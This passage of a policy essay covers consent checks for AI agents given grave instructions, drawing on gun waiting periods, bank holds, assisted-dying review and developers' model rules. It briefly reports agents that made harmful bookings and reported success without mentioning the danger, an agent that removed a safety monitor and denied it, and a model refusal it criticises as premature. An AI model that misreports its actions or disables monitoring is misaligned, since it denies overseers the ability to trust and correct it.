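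Some American states make people wait a few days before they can collect a handgun. These laws are a better test of delay because they impose a wait without any treatment. *Handgun waiting periods reduce gun deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) compared states before and after they introduced or repealed such laws. The study used data from 1970 to 2014 and separately examined a federal law that temporarily created waiting periods in the 1990s (Pacific Standard, *New Evidence Shows Waiting Periods for Gun Purchases Can Save Lives*). *The Case for Handgun Waiting Period Legislation* (Luca, 2020) puts the reduction in gun suicides at roughly 7% to 11%.

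Later work mostly supports the finding on suicide. UAB's *Study shows that gun purchase delays can reduce suicide rates*, a university news release, reports that Griffin Edwards and colleagues also found fewer suicides where buyers had to wait. Unlike Luca and colleagues, they found no effect on homicides. *Imperfect Synthetic Controls* estimates that handgun suicides in Wisconsin rose by about 30% in the four years after the state repealed its 48-hour wait in 2015.

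The Wisconsin estimate is less secure than the others. It is barely statistically significant (p = 0.046), and only 10% of it comes from comparing Wisconsin itself with similar states. More than half comes from Indiana and Mississippi, which are not among the eight comparison states the paper lists, so there may be a labelling error. A fall of 7% to 11% seems the safer figure. This figure is an average over all gun suicides, including those of people who already owned a gun and whom the law did not delay. The effect on people who actually had to wait must be considerably larger.

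An agent's delay may work less well than a state waiting period for gun purchases, because a gun buyer can't easily avoid the wait. A user whose agent makes him wait can open his banking app and send the money himself. That still takes some effort, which may be enough to stop a person whose impulse is already fading.

### Holds on suspicious payments

Banks already use software to delay instructions that may harm the customer. A program scores each payment for signs of fraud, and the bank can hold a high-scoring payment while it contacts the customer. Since October 2024, UK regulations have let banks hold a suspicious outgoing payment until the end of the fourth business day after the order, instead of the next business day. The bank needs reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the customer. It normally has to tell the customer about the delay, and it must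 cover any resulting interest or charges.

In the US, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokerage firms, allows longer holds for a narrower group. Its Rule 2165 covers customers aged 65 or over, and younger adults whose impairment leaves them unable to protect their own interests. A firm that reasonably believes someone is exploiting such a customer may hold a withdrawal or a trade for 15 business days. It can extend the hold by 10 more if its own review supports the suspicion, and by another 30 if it has also reported the case to a state authority or a court. The firm must also notify the person the customer named in advance as a trusted contact, unless it suspects that person of the exploitation.

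The effect on losses is hard to isolate. Britain's fraud losses for 2024 are weak evidence about the new power, which applied for only the last two months of the year. Banks also had to start reimbursing most victims that October, which gave them another reason to stop fraud. The number of customers who cancel during a hold isn't a reliable measure either, because some would have cancelled anyway. A bank could get a better estimate by comparing payments that scored just above the threshold for a hold with those that scored just below it.

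Both sets of rules apply only when another person is suspected of wrongdoing. A bank could hold the savings of a woman whose son has deceived her, but not those of a manic man who decided on his own to give everything away. A delay by an agent would therefore add the most protection when no fraudster is involved. The agent's developer would need the user to agree to such delays when first setting up the agent, preferably while the user is well.

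### A waiting period for an AI agent

An agent should begin a waiting period by recording the instruction in the user's own words, the reason they gave, what the agent told them about the consequences, and the relevant facts at the time, such as the balance and the recipient. Without the original wording, nobody can tell later whether the user has confirmed the same decision or a slightly different one. The agent should also tell the user when the wait will end and how to cancel.

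The right waiting period depends on how long the state it is meant to outlast usually lasts. Suppose, for simplicity, that such states end at a constant rate. If they last three hours on average, only about one in 3,000 will last longer than a day. If they last a month on average, as a manic episode might, 61% will last longer than 15 days and 5% longer than 90 days. A day is therefore a reasonable minimum for any grave instruction, but a delay long enough to reliably outlast mania would be a heavy burden on people who only want to use their own money.

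A developer can reduce that burden by delaying only the part that is hard to reverse. The agent might send a tenth of the savings now and hold the rest, so that a user with a valid wish can begin to act on it. It might continue the cancelled medicine deliveries for two weeks, since the user can leave the boxes unopened. The developer should also exempt cases where waiting would do more damage than a mistake, such as when a user needs to pay a deposit by Friday to keep his home. Oregon's experience suggests that people may use such an exemption increasingly often, so the developer should track how many instructions qualify.

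When the wait ends, the agent should ask again in a fresh session. If it opens with "Last month you decided to give your savings to your nephew. Shall I go ahead?", the user only has to say yes, and he may do so to avoid seeming inconsistent. It would be better to ask what he now wants to do with his savings, and why. The model that asks should not have access to his earlier answers, but a separate program can compare them with the new ones afterwards. A change of recipient or a reason that contradicts the old one matters much more than a change in wording.

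The agent then needs to confirm again just before it acts, because the facts may have changed since the second conversation. A user who confirmed on Monday may have lost his job on Wednesday. The final confirmation should state the amount, the recipient and what the user will have left. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which reports the conclusions of a workshop of 30 experts, suggests requiring authentication instead of a yes-or-no prompt for highly sensitive decisions. It also suggests fixed rules in the software that block certain actions however the model reasons. Such a rule could prevent the model from sending the money until all the earlier steps are complete.

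Finally, the authorisation should expire. Oregon patients can keep a prescription for years, but permission for a transfer does not need to last that long. If the user has not given final confirmation within, say, two weeks, the permission should lapse and the process start again. The same applies to payment mandates that a user signs in advance. As Jenkins and colleagues point out, an authorisation may carry different weight from one day to the next even when the task looks identical.

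### Why people click through confirmations

People stop reading prompts they see often. Clicking "yes" is almost always harmless, so they come to see the box as an obstacle and respond to its shape and position instead of its words. Jenkins and colleagues expect this to happen if agents ask for explicit consent to every decision, as it did with cookie banners on websites. A user who approves 30 steps a day will click "yes" almost 11,000 times in a year, and may then approve a step that concerns his life savings without noticing what it is.

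The experts propose asking less often, for example only when the agent departs from what the user would expect, though they acknowledge that nobody knows where to set the threshold. Developers can still use a sensitive trigger for grave instructions, even though it would lead the agent to question many people unnecessarily, because habituation depends on how many prompts each person sees, not on how many the system sends. Few people cancel a vital medicine more than once or twice in their lives, so even if the agent questioned every such cancellation, any one user would rarely be asked. Developers need to cut the routine prompts, such as those about opening files and booking tables.

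A confirmation for a grave action should also look different from a routine one and require more than a habitual click. The agent could ask the user to type how much money he will have left, which he can't do without thinking about it. This works only if developers reserve the format for grave actions, because users who have to type an answer before every purchase will start doing it automatically.

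### Withdrawing an instruction

In Canada, a person can withdraw a request for assisted dying at any time and in any manner. Patients who have waived final consent and then lost capacity can still refuse. According to Justice Canada's *Canada’s medical assistance in dying (MAID) law*, the waiver becomes invalid if the patient shows refusal or resistance through words, sounds or gestures, although reflexes don't count.

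An agent should likewise let a user stop a grave instruction without passing a test, giving a reason or finding the right menu, and it should pause if he says anything that sounds like "stop". Some of these pauses will be mistakes, and a relative with the user's phone could stop an instruction that the user wants. But a pause usually does little harm, because the user can ask again.

It is harder to make the withdrawal reach everyone who has already acted on the instruction. Suppose a user tells his agent to sell everything he owns and give away the proceeds. The agent asks a broker's agent to sell his shares, asks an estate agent's system to list his house, and schedules a transfer to a charity. When he changes his mind four days later, his own agent cancels the transfer. The broker's agent has already sold half of the shares and continues with the rest because nobody has told it to stop.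 Jenkins and colleagues warn of this kind of failure, in which another agent carries on as though the consent were still in effect, but they have not measured the risk.

Automatic retries make the problem worse because an agent could treat a cancelled sale as a failed one, then try again or look for another provider. The cancellation therefore has to end the task as well as the latest attempt. Information is even harder to recall, since stopping a transaction does not delete the user's address or bank details once a provider has stored them.

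The agent can limit the damage by ordering the steps carefully. It could obtain a valuation of the house during the waiting period, but should not tell anyone to sell until the user has given final confirmation. It should also keep a list of every person, service and agent it has instructed. If the user withdraws consent, it should notify each of them and ask for an acknowledgement. If the broker does not reply, the agent should tell the user at once and give him a number to call.

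A stronger safeguard is to give other agents only short permissions that they have to renew. If the broker's agent has to check every hour that the user's instruction is still in force, its permission will run out even if a message withdrawing the instruction is lost. A network fault could also interrupt a sale the user still wants, but for a grave and irreversible instruction, that is usually better than completing a sale the user no longer wants. Renewal works only if the broker's system supports it, and it cannot recall a payment that has already left the bank.

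## Second assessors, outside review and records

Asking a user again after a delay can show that the wish has passed, but an assessor who misread the first answer may misread the second in the same way. Most assisted-dying laws therefore require a second assessor, and many also have an outside body examine the case. Either can catch the first assessor's mistake, unless the same thing misleads them too.

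### What a second check adds

Suppose 1,000 users give an agent gravely harmful instructions, and 300 of them do not validly consent. A check catches 90% of the invalid instructions and passes 80% of the valid ones. It approves 590 instructions, 30 of them (5.1%) wrongly. A second check with the same accuracy then examines those 590. Suppose its errors are independent of the first check's, meaning that users who wrongly passed the first check are no more likely than other users without valid consent to pass the second. The second check then catches 27 of the 30 wrongful approvals, leaving 451 approvals, of which three (0.7%) are wrongful.

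If the second check repeats the first one's errors, it approves all 590 again. The developer then gains nothing from the second check and may be worse off, because two approvals look more reassuring than one.

| Arrangement | Approved | Wrongful approvals | Valid instructions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 590 | 30 (5.1%) | 140 |
| Second check that repeats the first one's errors | 590 | 30 (5.1%) | 140 |
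| Independent second check, both must approve | 451 | 3 (0.7%) | 252 |
| Two independent checks, a third settles disagreements | 636 | 8 (1.3%) | 73 |

Requiring approval from an independent second check blocks 112 more people who do consent, about four for every wrongful approval it prevents. A developer can avoid blocking most of these people by sending every instruction to both checks and using a third to settle the 278 cases in which they disagree. In the example, this arrangement produces fewer wrongful approvals and fewer wrongful blocks than a single check, but only because all three checks err independently.

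### How second opinions fail

Two doctors can be independent in law, with neither working for the other, and still make the same mistakes. If both ask only about the four abilities, both will pass the depressed man who no longer cares whether he lives, and neither will ask a mother about her son. Doctors in a small profession may also develop the same habits. In Ontario, 2% of the 460 practitioners who provided assisted deaths to people near death accounted for a quarter of those deaths, according to the Office of the Chief Coroner's *2023 Medical Assistance in Dying (MAiD) Review Team Annual Report*. Those nine or so practitioners must be very experienced, but if they are wrong about what makes a request sound, the mistake affects over a thousand patients a year.

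A second assessor who hears the first opinion before forming their own is also likely to lean towards it. Under Dutch law, the consulted doctor is supposed to see the patient alone, so that the patient can speak freely to someone not involved in the case. The Dutch review committees (Regionale Toetsingscommissies Euthanasie) write in their latest annual report, *Jaarverslag 2025*, that consulted doctors regularly fail to do this. In several cases, the doctor who was going to perform the euthanasia sat in on the conversation. Marie-José Burger, an ethicist on one of the committees, explains that even eye contact with a relative or their own doctor can stop patients from speaking openly, for example because they don't want to go back on an earlier choice. The consulted doctor may also feel less free to keep asking questions.

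An Ontario case shows how little a second opinion can add. Coelho (2025), a family doctor and critic of Canada's assisted dying system who sits on the province's death review committee, describes a man with metastatic cancer who had become delirious. His treating team said he no longer had capacity. A practitioner withheld his sedation, tried to rouse him, and accepted a mouthed "yes", nods and blinks as evidence of capacity. The same practitioner then arranged for the second assessor to see him by video. The second assessor may have judged honestly, but was judging a situation that the first had set up.

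With AI assessors, a developer can enforce the separation more strictly than a hospital can. The second assessor should receive the facts, such as the balance and the payee, but should see the first assessor's verdict and reasons only after recording its own verdict.

Applicants, or people acting for them, can also keep looking until they find assessors who agree. If a user needs two approvals and each assessor independently has a 10% chance of wrongly approving, the chance of getting two wrongful approvals is 1% when the user can approach only two assessors and 26% when the user can approach ten. The real chance could be higher, because people can find out which assessors are lenient.

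Coelho describes a woman in her 80s who had complications after surgery. She asked for an assessment but told the assessor she preferred palliative care, for personal and religious reasons. The next day her husband, who was exhausted from caring for her, took her to an emergency department, which sent her home. After a hospice turned her down, he asked the provincial coordination service for an urgent assessment, and a new assessor found her eligible. The first assessor raised concerns about the urgency, her sudden change of mind and her husband's exhaustion, and asked to see her again. The new assessor refused, saying the case was urgent. A third practitioner came in that evening, and she died that night.

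She may really have changed her mind, since pain and being refused a hospice bed can change what a person wants. But approval from two of the three assessors was enough, and the one who objected knew the most about what she had wanted the day before. If an agent lets a new assessor replace one who objected, it should at least require the new assessor to answer the objection in writing.

It is uncertain how often applicants shop around for a willing assessor. Among people who died on Canada's second track in Ontario in 2023, nearly 8% had made an earlier request, compared with 2% on the first track. Assessors had apparently found 44% of those earlier requesters ineligible on the second track and 17% on the first, only about 20 people in total. Some of them had presumably become more ill since. In the Netherlands, doctors from a specialist organisation, Expertisecentrum Euthanasie, handled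 14% of all reported cases in 2025 but 55% of those based on psychiatric illness. Many of its patients come because their own doctor finds the request too complicated or objects to euthanasia on principle, so a change of doctor is poor evidence of an invalid request.

### Two copies of one model

The cheapest second assessor for an AI agent is another copy of the same model, but that copy is also the assessor most likely to repeat the agent's errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which changing the instructions or the randomness of a model's output did little to vary its answers. A second copy may catch an occasional slip, but if the model mistakes a fluent reason for a sound one, the copy is likely to make the same mistake.

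Using another company's model as the second assessor helps less than one might expect, because models often make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas choosing at random among the wrong answers would give 33%. Agreement was higher between models from the same company. It was also higher between more accurate models, even from different companies, which suggests that the problem may grow as models improve. Kim and colleagues also had some models grade others, and found that a grader marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. A model reviewing another's verdict on consent could approve a wrong verdict for the same reason.

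Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what such agreement costs a panel. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means identical ones. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

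effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

In this formula, n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation. For nine judges, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this figure above 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. The panel scored 72.0%, almost the same as its best member (71.8%), and on two other sets of questions the best member beat the panel.

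If the errors of the two checks in the 1,000-instruction example had a correlation of 0.39, the checks would together approve about 505 instructions, about 14 of them wrongly (2.7%). This would still be a useful improvement on 5.1%, but the developer who assumed independence would expect only three wrongful approvals.

Kohli's figure may not carry over to capacity interviews, because the models are no longer the latest and people often disagree about the sentences used. But Kohli found similar results on a different reasoning task, with other prompts, and when the models reasoned step by step. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) applies the same formula to panels of AI judges and uses a small set of cases with trusted answers to measure the correlation. No such set exists for consent, because experienced assessors disagree about real people. A developer could partly replace it with scripted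 simulated users, such as a mother whose son is dictating her replies, and count how often both checks miss the same case.

The two assessors are less likely to make the same mistake if they work from different evidence. One could interview the user while the other looks only at payment history and recent changes to the account. The man who wrongly believes that he is bankrupt might persuade the first assessor but not the second.

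### The organ donor's advocate

Living organ donation is closer than assisted dying to an agent's hardest cases in that a healthy person accepts an operation and the loss of an organ for someone else's benefit. People can therefore ask to donate without having a particular diagnosis, and those most likely to pressure them are the ones who stand to gain. A mother who gives her savings to her son is in a similar position.

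In the UK, an Independent Assessor acting for the Human Tissue Authority must interview every potential donor of a solid organ to check for pressure, inducement or coercion. *Serial Living Solid Organ Donation* reports that Independent Living Donor Advocates have a similar role in the US. An advocate differs from a second doctor because the advocate's first duty, as *Patient Advocacy in Vascularized Composite Allotransplantation* describes it, is to the vulnerable person, while the transplant team has a patient who needs the organ. The advocate therefore has a reason to ask questions that might stop the operation.

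*Risk Assessment and Management for Potential Living Kidney Donors* proposes a fuller procedure, in which an independent commission rules out coercion and profit and gives a joint written opinion. The commission can ask for further assessments or more time. Every member signs the final report, and copies go to the donor, the recipient and the court that authorises the donation. These requirements make it much harder for one member's doubts to be overlooked than in the case of the woman in her 80s.

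An advocate can also push too hard for refusal. *Respecting living kidney donor autonomy* points out that people worry much more about relatives who pressure someone into donating than about doctors who pressure a willing donor into declining. The paper argues that donors with health problems should get the same protection from coercion as other donors, without extra suspicion. An agent's advocate model would need the same restraint. It should find out what the mother wants when her son is not involved, then help her refuse or give him the money, whichever she chooses.

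### What reviewers found in Ontario

Outside review can show where assessors go wrong, and Ontario's review is among the more thorough. Nurses with a coroner's investigative powers examine every reported assisted death and ask a representative of the person who died about any concerns. They found no concerns in 3,861 of the 4,644 deaths in 2023, or 83%. Coroner investigators looked into 315. About half of these investigations began because of an accident or injury, such as a fall, so the total is a poor measure of problems with consent. The coroner's office gave practitioners feedback on 3.7% of first-track deaths and 14.7% of second-track deaths.

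Since January 2024, a committee of 16 people from medicine, law, ethics, social work and other fields has studied selected cases in more depth. One of its reports covers deaths that took place on the day of the request or the day after. *Same-day assisted suicide in Canada, report reveals*, by Right To Life UK, which campaigns against assisted dying, gives the report's 2023 figures as 65 same-day deaths and 154 next-day deaths. Western Standard, a Canadian news site, gives the same total of 219. The coroner's annual report has the same next-day figure but only 54 same-day deaths. By either count, these were between 4% and 5% of assisted deaths. Such speed is lawful on the first track and may be merciful for someone with days to live, but it leaves a second assessor almost no time to find anything the first missed.

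Ontario's Office of the Chief Coroner's *Navigating Vulnerability in Non-Reasonably Foreseeable Natural Deaths* (2024) describes the committee's discussion of three people who were not near death. One was a man in his 40s with inflammatory bowel disease, a history of suicidal episodes, and continuing alcohol and opioid misuse. His assessors did not explore his substance use, and nobody offered him treatment for addiction. He depended on his family for housing and money. The provider had noted that they had concerns, but the file contained no input from them. A psychiatrist had first told him about assisted dying, and the provider later drove him to the place where he died. Some members thought the drive could have put pressure on him, while others thought it was kind.

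Another case involved a woman in her 50s with multiple chemical sensitivities and a history of depression and trauma. She had spent years looking for housing that did not make her ill, and the isolation this caused contributed greatly to her request. Many members would have found her ineligible, because they thought her request stemmed from either psychiatric problems or a lack of suitable housing. Others thought that her condition qualified and that better housing would not have ended her suffering.

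The committee chose these cases because they were unusual, so the cases do not show how often such things happen, though the office says the themes are "not uncommon". The committee did not try to reach consensus or count votes, and its members disagreed. If 16 specialists with a full file and plenty of time cannot agree on whether a request should have gone ahead, two assessors who agree within an afternoon may just have the same outlook.

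### Low fault rates in the Netherlands and Belgium

The Dutch committees judged more than 11,200 reports in 2025, while clearing a backlog. They found that the doctor had not met all the legal requirements in seven cases, or about one in 1,600. Five concerned how the doctor carried out the procedure. Of the other two, one involved a doctor who had been present at the independent consultation, and the other was a psychiatric case in which no independent psychiatrist had given an opinion. The committees did not find that the request was involuntary in any of the seven cases.

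Defenders see such figures as evidence that doctors follow the law. *Euthanasia in Dementia*, a review of Dutch and Belgian practice, says that the committees ensure consistent and transparent assessment and that doctors who break the rules may face prosecution. In *How does regulation influence euthanasia practice in Belgium?*, doctors and nurses described many influences on their practice besides the official review, including professional guidance and criminal trials. A low fault rate could therefore reflect care that doctors take long before a reviewer sees the file.

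Critics reply that the reviewers see what the doctor chooses to report. According to BioEdge, David Miller and Scott Kim studied 33 Dutch cases from 2012 to 2016 in which doctors had failed to meet the requirements. They concluded that the committees struggle to judge whether doctors applied the criteria correctly and depend on the doctors' openness. The Regionale Toetsingscommissies Euthanasie describe a procedure that fits this account. Staff marked 95% of the 2025 reports as raising no questions. A full committee still read each of those online but moved only 65 to a meeting. Committees invited doctors to explain themselves in 23 cases. On voluntariness, they ask whether the doctor could reasonably have become convinced that the request was voluntary, which is easier to satisfy than a test of whether the request was in fact voluntary.

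The low fault rate is good evidence that Dutch doctors complete the steps that reviewers can check in a file, such as consulting a colleague, but it is weak evidence that the requests were valid. A doctor deceived by a patient's family will write a sincere and convincing report.

Belgium's commission sees even less at first, because it reads only the anonymous part of the doctor's two-part form and opens the part with names only if a majority wants to. *Improving control over euthanasia of persons with psychiatric illness* reports that it opened the second part in 21.8% of the 24,522 cases up to 2020, usually to ask for more information. The anonymity protects patients, but it also hid a conflict of interest in *Mortier v. Belgium*, a case about a 64-year-old woman with depression. The European Court of Human Rights found that a doctor on the commission could stay silent and vote on a case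 of his own. According to *Media coverage of Belgium's first criminal case concerning euthanasia for psychiatric patients*, the court held that this lack of independence violated the right to life.

Reviewers cannot examine cases that nobody reports. Belgian law requires doctors to report every case of euthanasia, but the commission's figures cannot show how many go unreported. An agent could also fail to report cases without being dishonest. If it does not recognise that cancelling a delivery is dangerous, it will run no consent check and create no record. Reviewers therefore need a random sample of the cancellations and transfers that the agent treated as ordinary, as well as the cases it marked as grave.

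Outsiders often cannot check the reviewers' work either. *Assisted death in eating disorders* cites a study that found only 16 of 27 jurisdictions with legal assisted dying regularly publish reports, and most of those reports contain little detail.

### What an agent could record, and for whom

A useful record would let a stranger reconstruct why the agent acted. It should contain the instruction, the user's reasons, the questions and answers, each assessor's verdict and when it was reached, any objection and the reply to it, earlier refusals, and the version of each model. It should also state what the agent could not establish, such as whether anyone else was present. Dutch consultants do not always record whether they saw the patient alone, and when they leave it out, the committees cannot tell.

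Alongside the agent's own reports, separate software should log the pages the agent opened and the actions it took, in a form that the agent cannot edit. In the SEAM tests, agents that made harmful bookings typically reported success without mentioning the danger, so a reviewer who read only their reports would have found nothing wrong.

The user should be able to see the whole record and correct mistakes in it. The developer needs enough of it to find faults that recur across many users, and an outside reviewer needs enough to check that the developer is looking for them. Most of the developer's and reviewer's work does not require names, so a developer could borrow the Belgian form's design and put identities in a sealed part that reviewers open only when they have doubts. To avoid the Belgian conflict of interest, someone who can see the names should first exclude any reviewer with a connection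 to the case, and the developer should not choose which records the outside reviewer reads.

A record of this kind can harm the user if the wrong person reads it. It might show that a woman told her agent she was afraid of her son, and the son might have her password. An insurer, an employer or the other side in a divorce could also want it. The agent could keep details about pressure on the user behind a separate login and out of ordinary notifications. Deleting everything quickly would protect privacy better, but a user who discovers the harm a year later would have no evidence. A reasonable compromise is to keep full records only for grave instructions that the agent carried out, for about as long as the user could bring a claim, and to shorten the rest to a note of the check and its outcome.

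### Clinicians and trusted contacts

An agent should suggest a clinician, who can examine the user, when the user's answers leave capacity in doubt, when illness, drink or drugs may be affecting the decision, or when the instruction concerns treatment. For treatment, the agent should suggest the prescriber or pharmacist first. If the user seems to be in immediate danger, the agent should help them reach emergency or crisis services at once and leave the consent check for later. A clinician can also offer help as well as an assessment. In the case of the man with bowel disease, the Ontario committee mainly criticised his assessors for deciding whether he qualified without dealing with his addiction or isolation.

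An agent could also call a trusted contact, as American brokerage firms must when they hold a suspicious withdrawal. The contact may know that the user stopped sleeping last week, or that the user has never mentioned the charity about to receive the money. Many members of the Ontario committee thought that the man's family could have given his assessors a fuller picture. The committee advised practitioners to document how they involved a family or why they did not. Some members added that if the family and the person cannot agree, the person still decides.

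The contact may have a stake in the outcome, though. *Development of an intervention to improve access to living-donor kidney transplantation* describes a proposal to give each patient an advocate as part of a programme to help kidney patients find living donors. A dialysis nurse objected that a husband in that role would have "a vested interest in getting that kidney". Similarly, the husband of the woman in her 80s was the person closest to her, but his exhaustion worried the first assessor. An agent should therefore let users name two contacts, and never consult one who would receive the money or be relieved of caring for the user.

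The user may also refuse to involve anyone else. The woman in *Mortier* did not want her children involved, and her son complained to the European Court that the authorities should have included him. *Euthanasia of a person with a psychiatric disorder* explains that the court rejected this complaint because her doctors had a duty of confidentiality and had done all they reasonably could by suggesting several times that she contact her children. An agent can likewise propose a call and accept a refusal, though it may still count the refusal as a reason to wait. The main exception should be when life is in danger and the user agreed beforehand, while well, that the agent could contact someone in that situation without asking again. Even then, the agent can ask the contact to ring the user without revealing what the user has said.

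Every alert and record gives users a reason to say less. The Ontario report notes that some people who request assisted dying are reluctant to identify themselves as disabled because they worry it could affect their request. A user who expects the agent to ring his sister may stop mentioning how he feels. The man with bipolar disorder might do the same after the agent balked at his train tickets.

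This loss can outweigh the benefit. Suppose alerting contacts raises the share of invalid instructions a check catches from 90% to 95% among users who still speak openly, but the check catches only 50% among those who stop. The alerts do more harm than good once about 11% of the users without valid consent stop speaking openly. These numbers are invented, but a developer could estimate the real ones by introducing alerts for some users first and comparing how much users with and without them disclose. The developer should also tell users, before they confide anything, exactly what would lead the agent to contact someone and what it would pass on.

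## What developers' rules and the law require now

Several AI developers publish rules on how their models should treat users in danger. These rules cover support for people in crisis, dangerous information and risky actions, but none covers assessing whether a user has the capacity to give an instruction. The law applies to the people and companies behind an agent, and some acts are crimes even when the person harmed validly consented.

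### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how its models should behave. The current version was published on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take "more consequential actions" and need to understand people's intentions as well as their instructions. One of the new version's five values is facilitating human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

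A model that looks for the intention behind an instruction might start deciding what its user really wants. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the passage in which OpenAI tries to prevent this. The model should consider how a user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more carefully, and it can raise these points. But a prediction that the user will later change his mind does not count as "a decision the user has already made". One of OpenAI's examples is a user who might regret sending an angry email.

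Under this rule, an agent could warn a manic user that giving away his savings would leave him unable to pay next month's rent, but it could not refuse just because it expected him to regret the gift. The rule protects competent users from an overconfident model, but it gives little guidance on a user who listens to the warning, says he has thought about it, and is too ill to give the warning any weight. Mowshowitz criticises many of the new examples because their answers are obvious, so they do not teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The angry email example has this weakness, because almost any adult can reflect on an email once somebody suggests it.

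The previous version (OpenAI, 2025) sets detailed rules for how the model handles self-harm. It ranks rules by who can override them. Nobody outside OpenAI can override a root-level rule, whereas a user-level rule is a default that the user can explicitly switch off. One root-level rule is that the model "must not encourage or enable self-harm". The model should be just as cautious when the context strongly suggests a credible risk to the user's life, even if the user has not mentioned suicide. In one example, a user who has lost his job and cannot pay his rent asks where to buy an ordinary household item. The model should express concern and suggest sources of help instead of naming a shop.

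In another example, which is closer to a consent check, a user who feels "incredible" after two nights without sleep asks for the cheapest flights to Iceland the next day. OpenAI says the model should suggest rest and a conversation with a professional or someone he trusts, and it classes listing the flights as a violation. The model is responding to signs that the user's judgement may be impaired, but it doesn't ask him any questions and has no instructions on what answer would justify listing the flights. The refusal also comes very early. Searching for flights might add to his excitement, but it doesn't commit him to the trip, and the agent could still pause before buying a ticket.

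In the 2025 version's section on illicit behaviour, OpenAI tells models never to ask about a user's intent in order to decide whether to refuse or comply. The rule makes some sense there, since a person planning a crime will probably lie. But a consent check consists largely of such questions, so a developer who adds one would need to make clear that the rule does not cover instructions that harm only the user.

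### Side effects that the user can override

The 2025 version also has a root-level rule that an agent should minimise side effects, especially irreversible ones, and prefer steps it can easily undo. For example, it should offer to archive old emails instead of deleting them. Mowshowitz reports that the 2026 version moves this rule to user level, so a user can now override it. He regrets the change, but passes on an assessment from Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, that it makes no practical difference given what users could already authorise.

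The rule would give limited protection at either level. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents controlling side effects as part of how an agent should fill in details that its instructions leave out. But when a user tells an agent to give away all his savings, losing them is the effect he asked for. The rule is more relevant to consequences he has not mentioned, such as a rent payment that will fail on Friday. Here the move to user level could matter, because a manic user could tell the agent to ignore consequences, and that permission would come from the person whose judgement is in doubt.

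### Support, information and action

Suppose a user tells his agent that he can't go on, then asks it to cancel deliveries of the medicine he depends on. The agent can support him by listening and giving him a crisis line number, withhold information that would help him hurt himself, and decline to cancel the deliveries. It can do any of these without the others, but OpenAI's examples mostly combine them in one sympathetic refusal.

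The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec places its instructions on support at user level. It tells models to acknowledge the user's feelings and gently suggest further help, without offering a diagnosis or ending the conversation. For users under 18, OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* calls for extra care with topics such as self-harm and with requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. An agent could follow all of this advice and still cancel the user's medicine. Similarly, in the Transluce tests, models in conversation urged users to seek support and then supplied what the users had asked for.

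The ban on "enabling" self-harm covers both information and action, but the two call for different treatment. The man who stops his medicine because of a misleading website needs to hear about the danger. With a suicidal user, an agent has reason to say less about the danger and more about where to get help. The agent may not know at first which user it is talking to, but in either case it can safely leave the medicine deliveries in place while it finds out. The rule on action can therefore be simpler than the rule on information.

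### Other developers and required confirmations

Anthropic gives more weight to the user's choice. Under the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, when someone wants help with a legal activity that is dangerous only to themselves, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally err on the side of autonomy. Claude should also always point people to emergency services or basic safety information when life is at risk, even if the company using the model has told it otherwise. Favouring autonomy is reasonable for someone planning a risky climb, but without a way to check that the choice is really the user's own, Claude would also tend to favour the wishes of a user in a manic episode.

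Google's guidelines bar its Gemini app from giving instructions for suicide and other self-harm. This rule covers information and would not clearly apply to making a bank transfer or cancelling a delivery.

Developers mostly rely on asking for confirmation before an agent acts. OpenAI tells models to lean towards asking before a step that could have bad consequences if the instruction seems to conflict with what the user wants, may be a mistake by the user, or has an unclear source. Anthropic's constitution says that pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile just before a destructive action. Google's Gemini model for operating computers, released in October 2025, came with a safety service that can require the user's confirmation before steps such as a purchase.

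Agents do not always ask for confirmation when they should. OpenAI tested Operator, its first agent for using websites, on 607 tasks before releasing it in January 2025. On average, Operator asked in 92% of the cases where it should have. OpenAI also trained it to refuse some tasks, such as bank transfers. A ban removes the need for a consent check, but it also blocks every transfer the user validly wants.

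Even a confirmation that never failed would not test capacity or voluntariness, but some of OpenAI's other rules would suit a consent procedure. An agent should work within an agreed scope that covers what it may spend and when it must pause. The scope expires after a set time, and any other agent it brings in must obey a request to stop. Grave instructions need similar expiring permissions and withdrawal messages. OpenAI also forbids actions outside the agreed scope even when they seem to be in the user's interest, and counts it as overstepping if a model calls the police for a user who is frightened of a stranger outside. An agent would therefore need the user's permission beforehand to call a trusted contact.

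Models do not reliably follow any of these rules. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. She adds that a week earlier the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it. This unreliability is another reason to enforce a waiting period through fixed rules in the software.

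### Assisting suicide as a crime

A user's instruction does not make an unlawful act lawful. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) compares software with human agents, who act for another person, the principal. A principal's authority never overrides the law, and a human agent who misbehaves can face financial or criminal penalties. Software cannot face these penalties, so any penalty has to fall on a person or a company.

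In England and Wales, the Suicide Act 1961 abolished the crime of suicide but kept it a crime to help. Section 2 now makes it an offence to do something capable of encouraging or assisting another person's suicide or attempted suicide, if the act is intended to encourage or assist it. The maximum sentence is 14 years in prison. The offence does not require anyone to die, and the helper does not need to know who the other person is.

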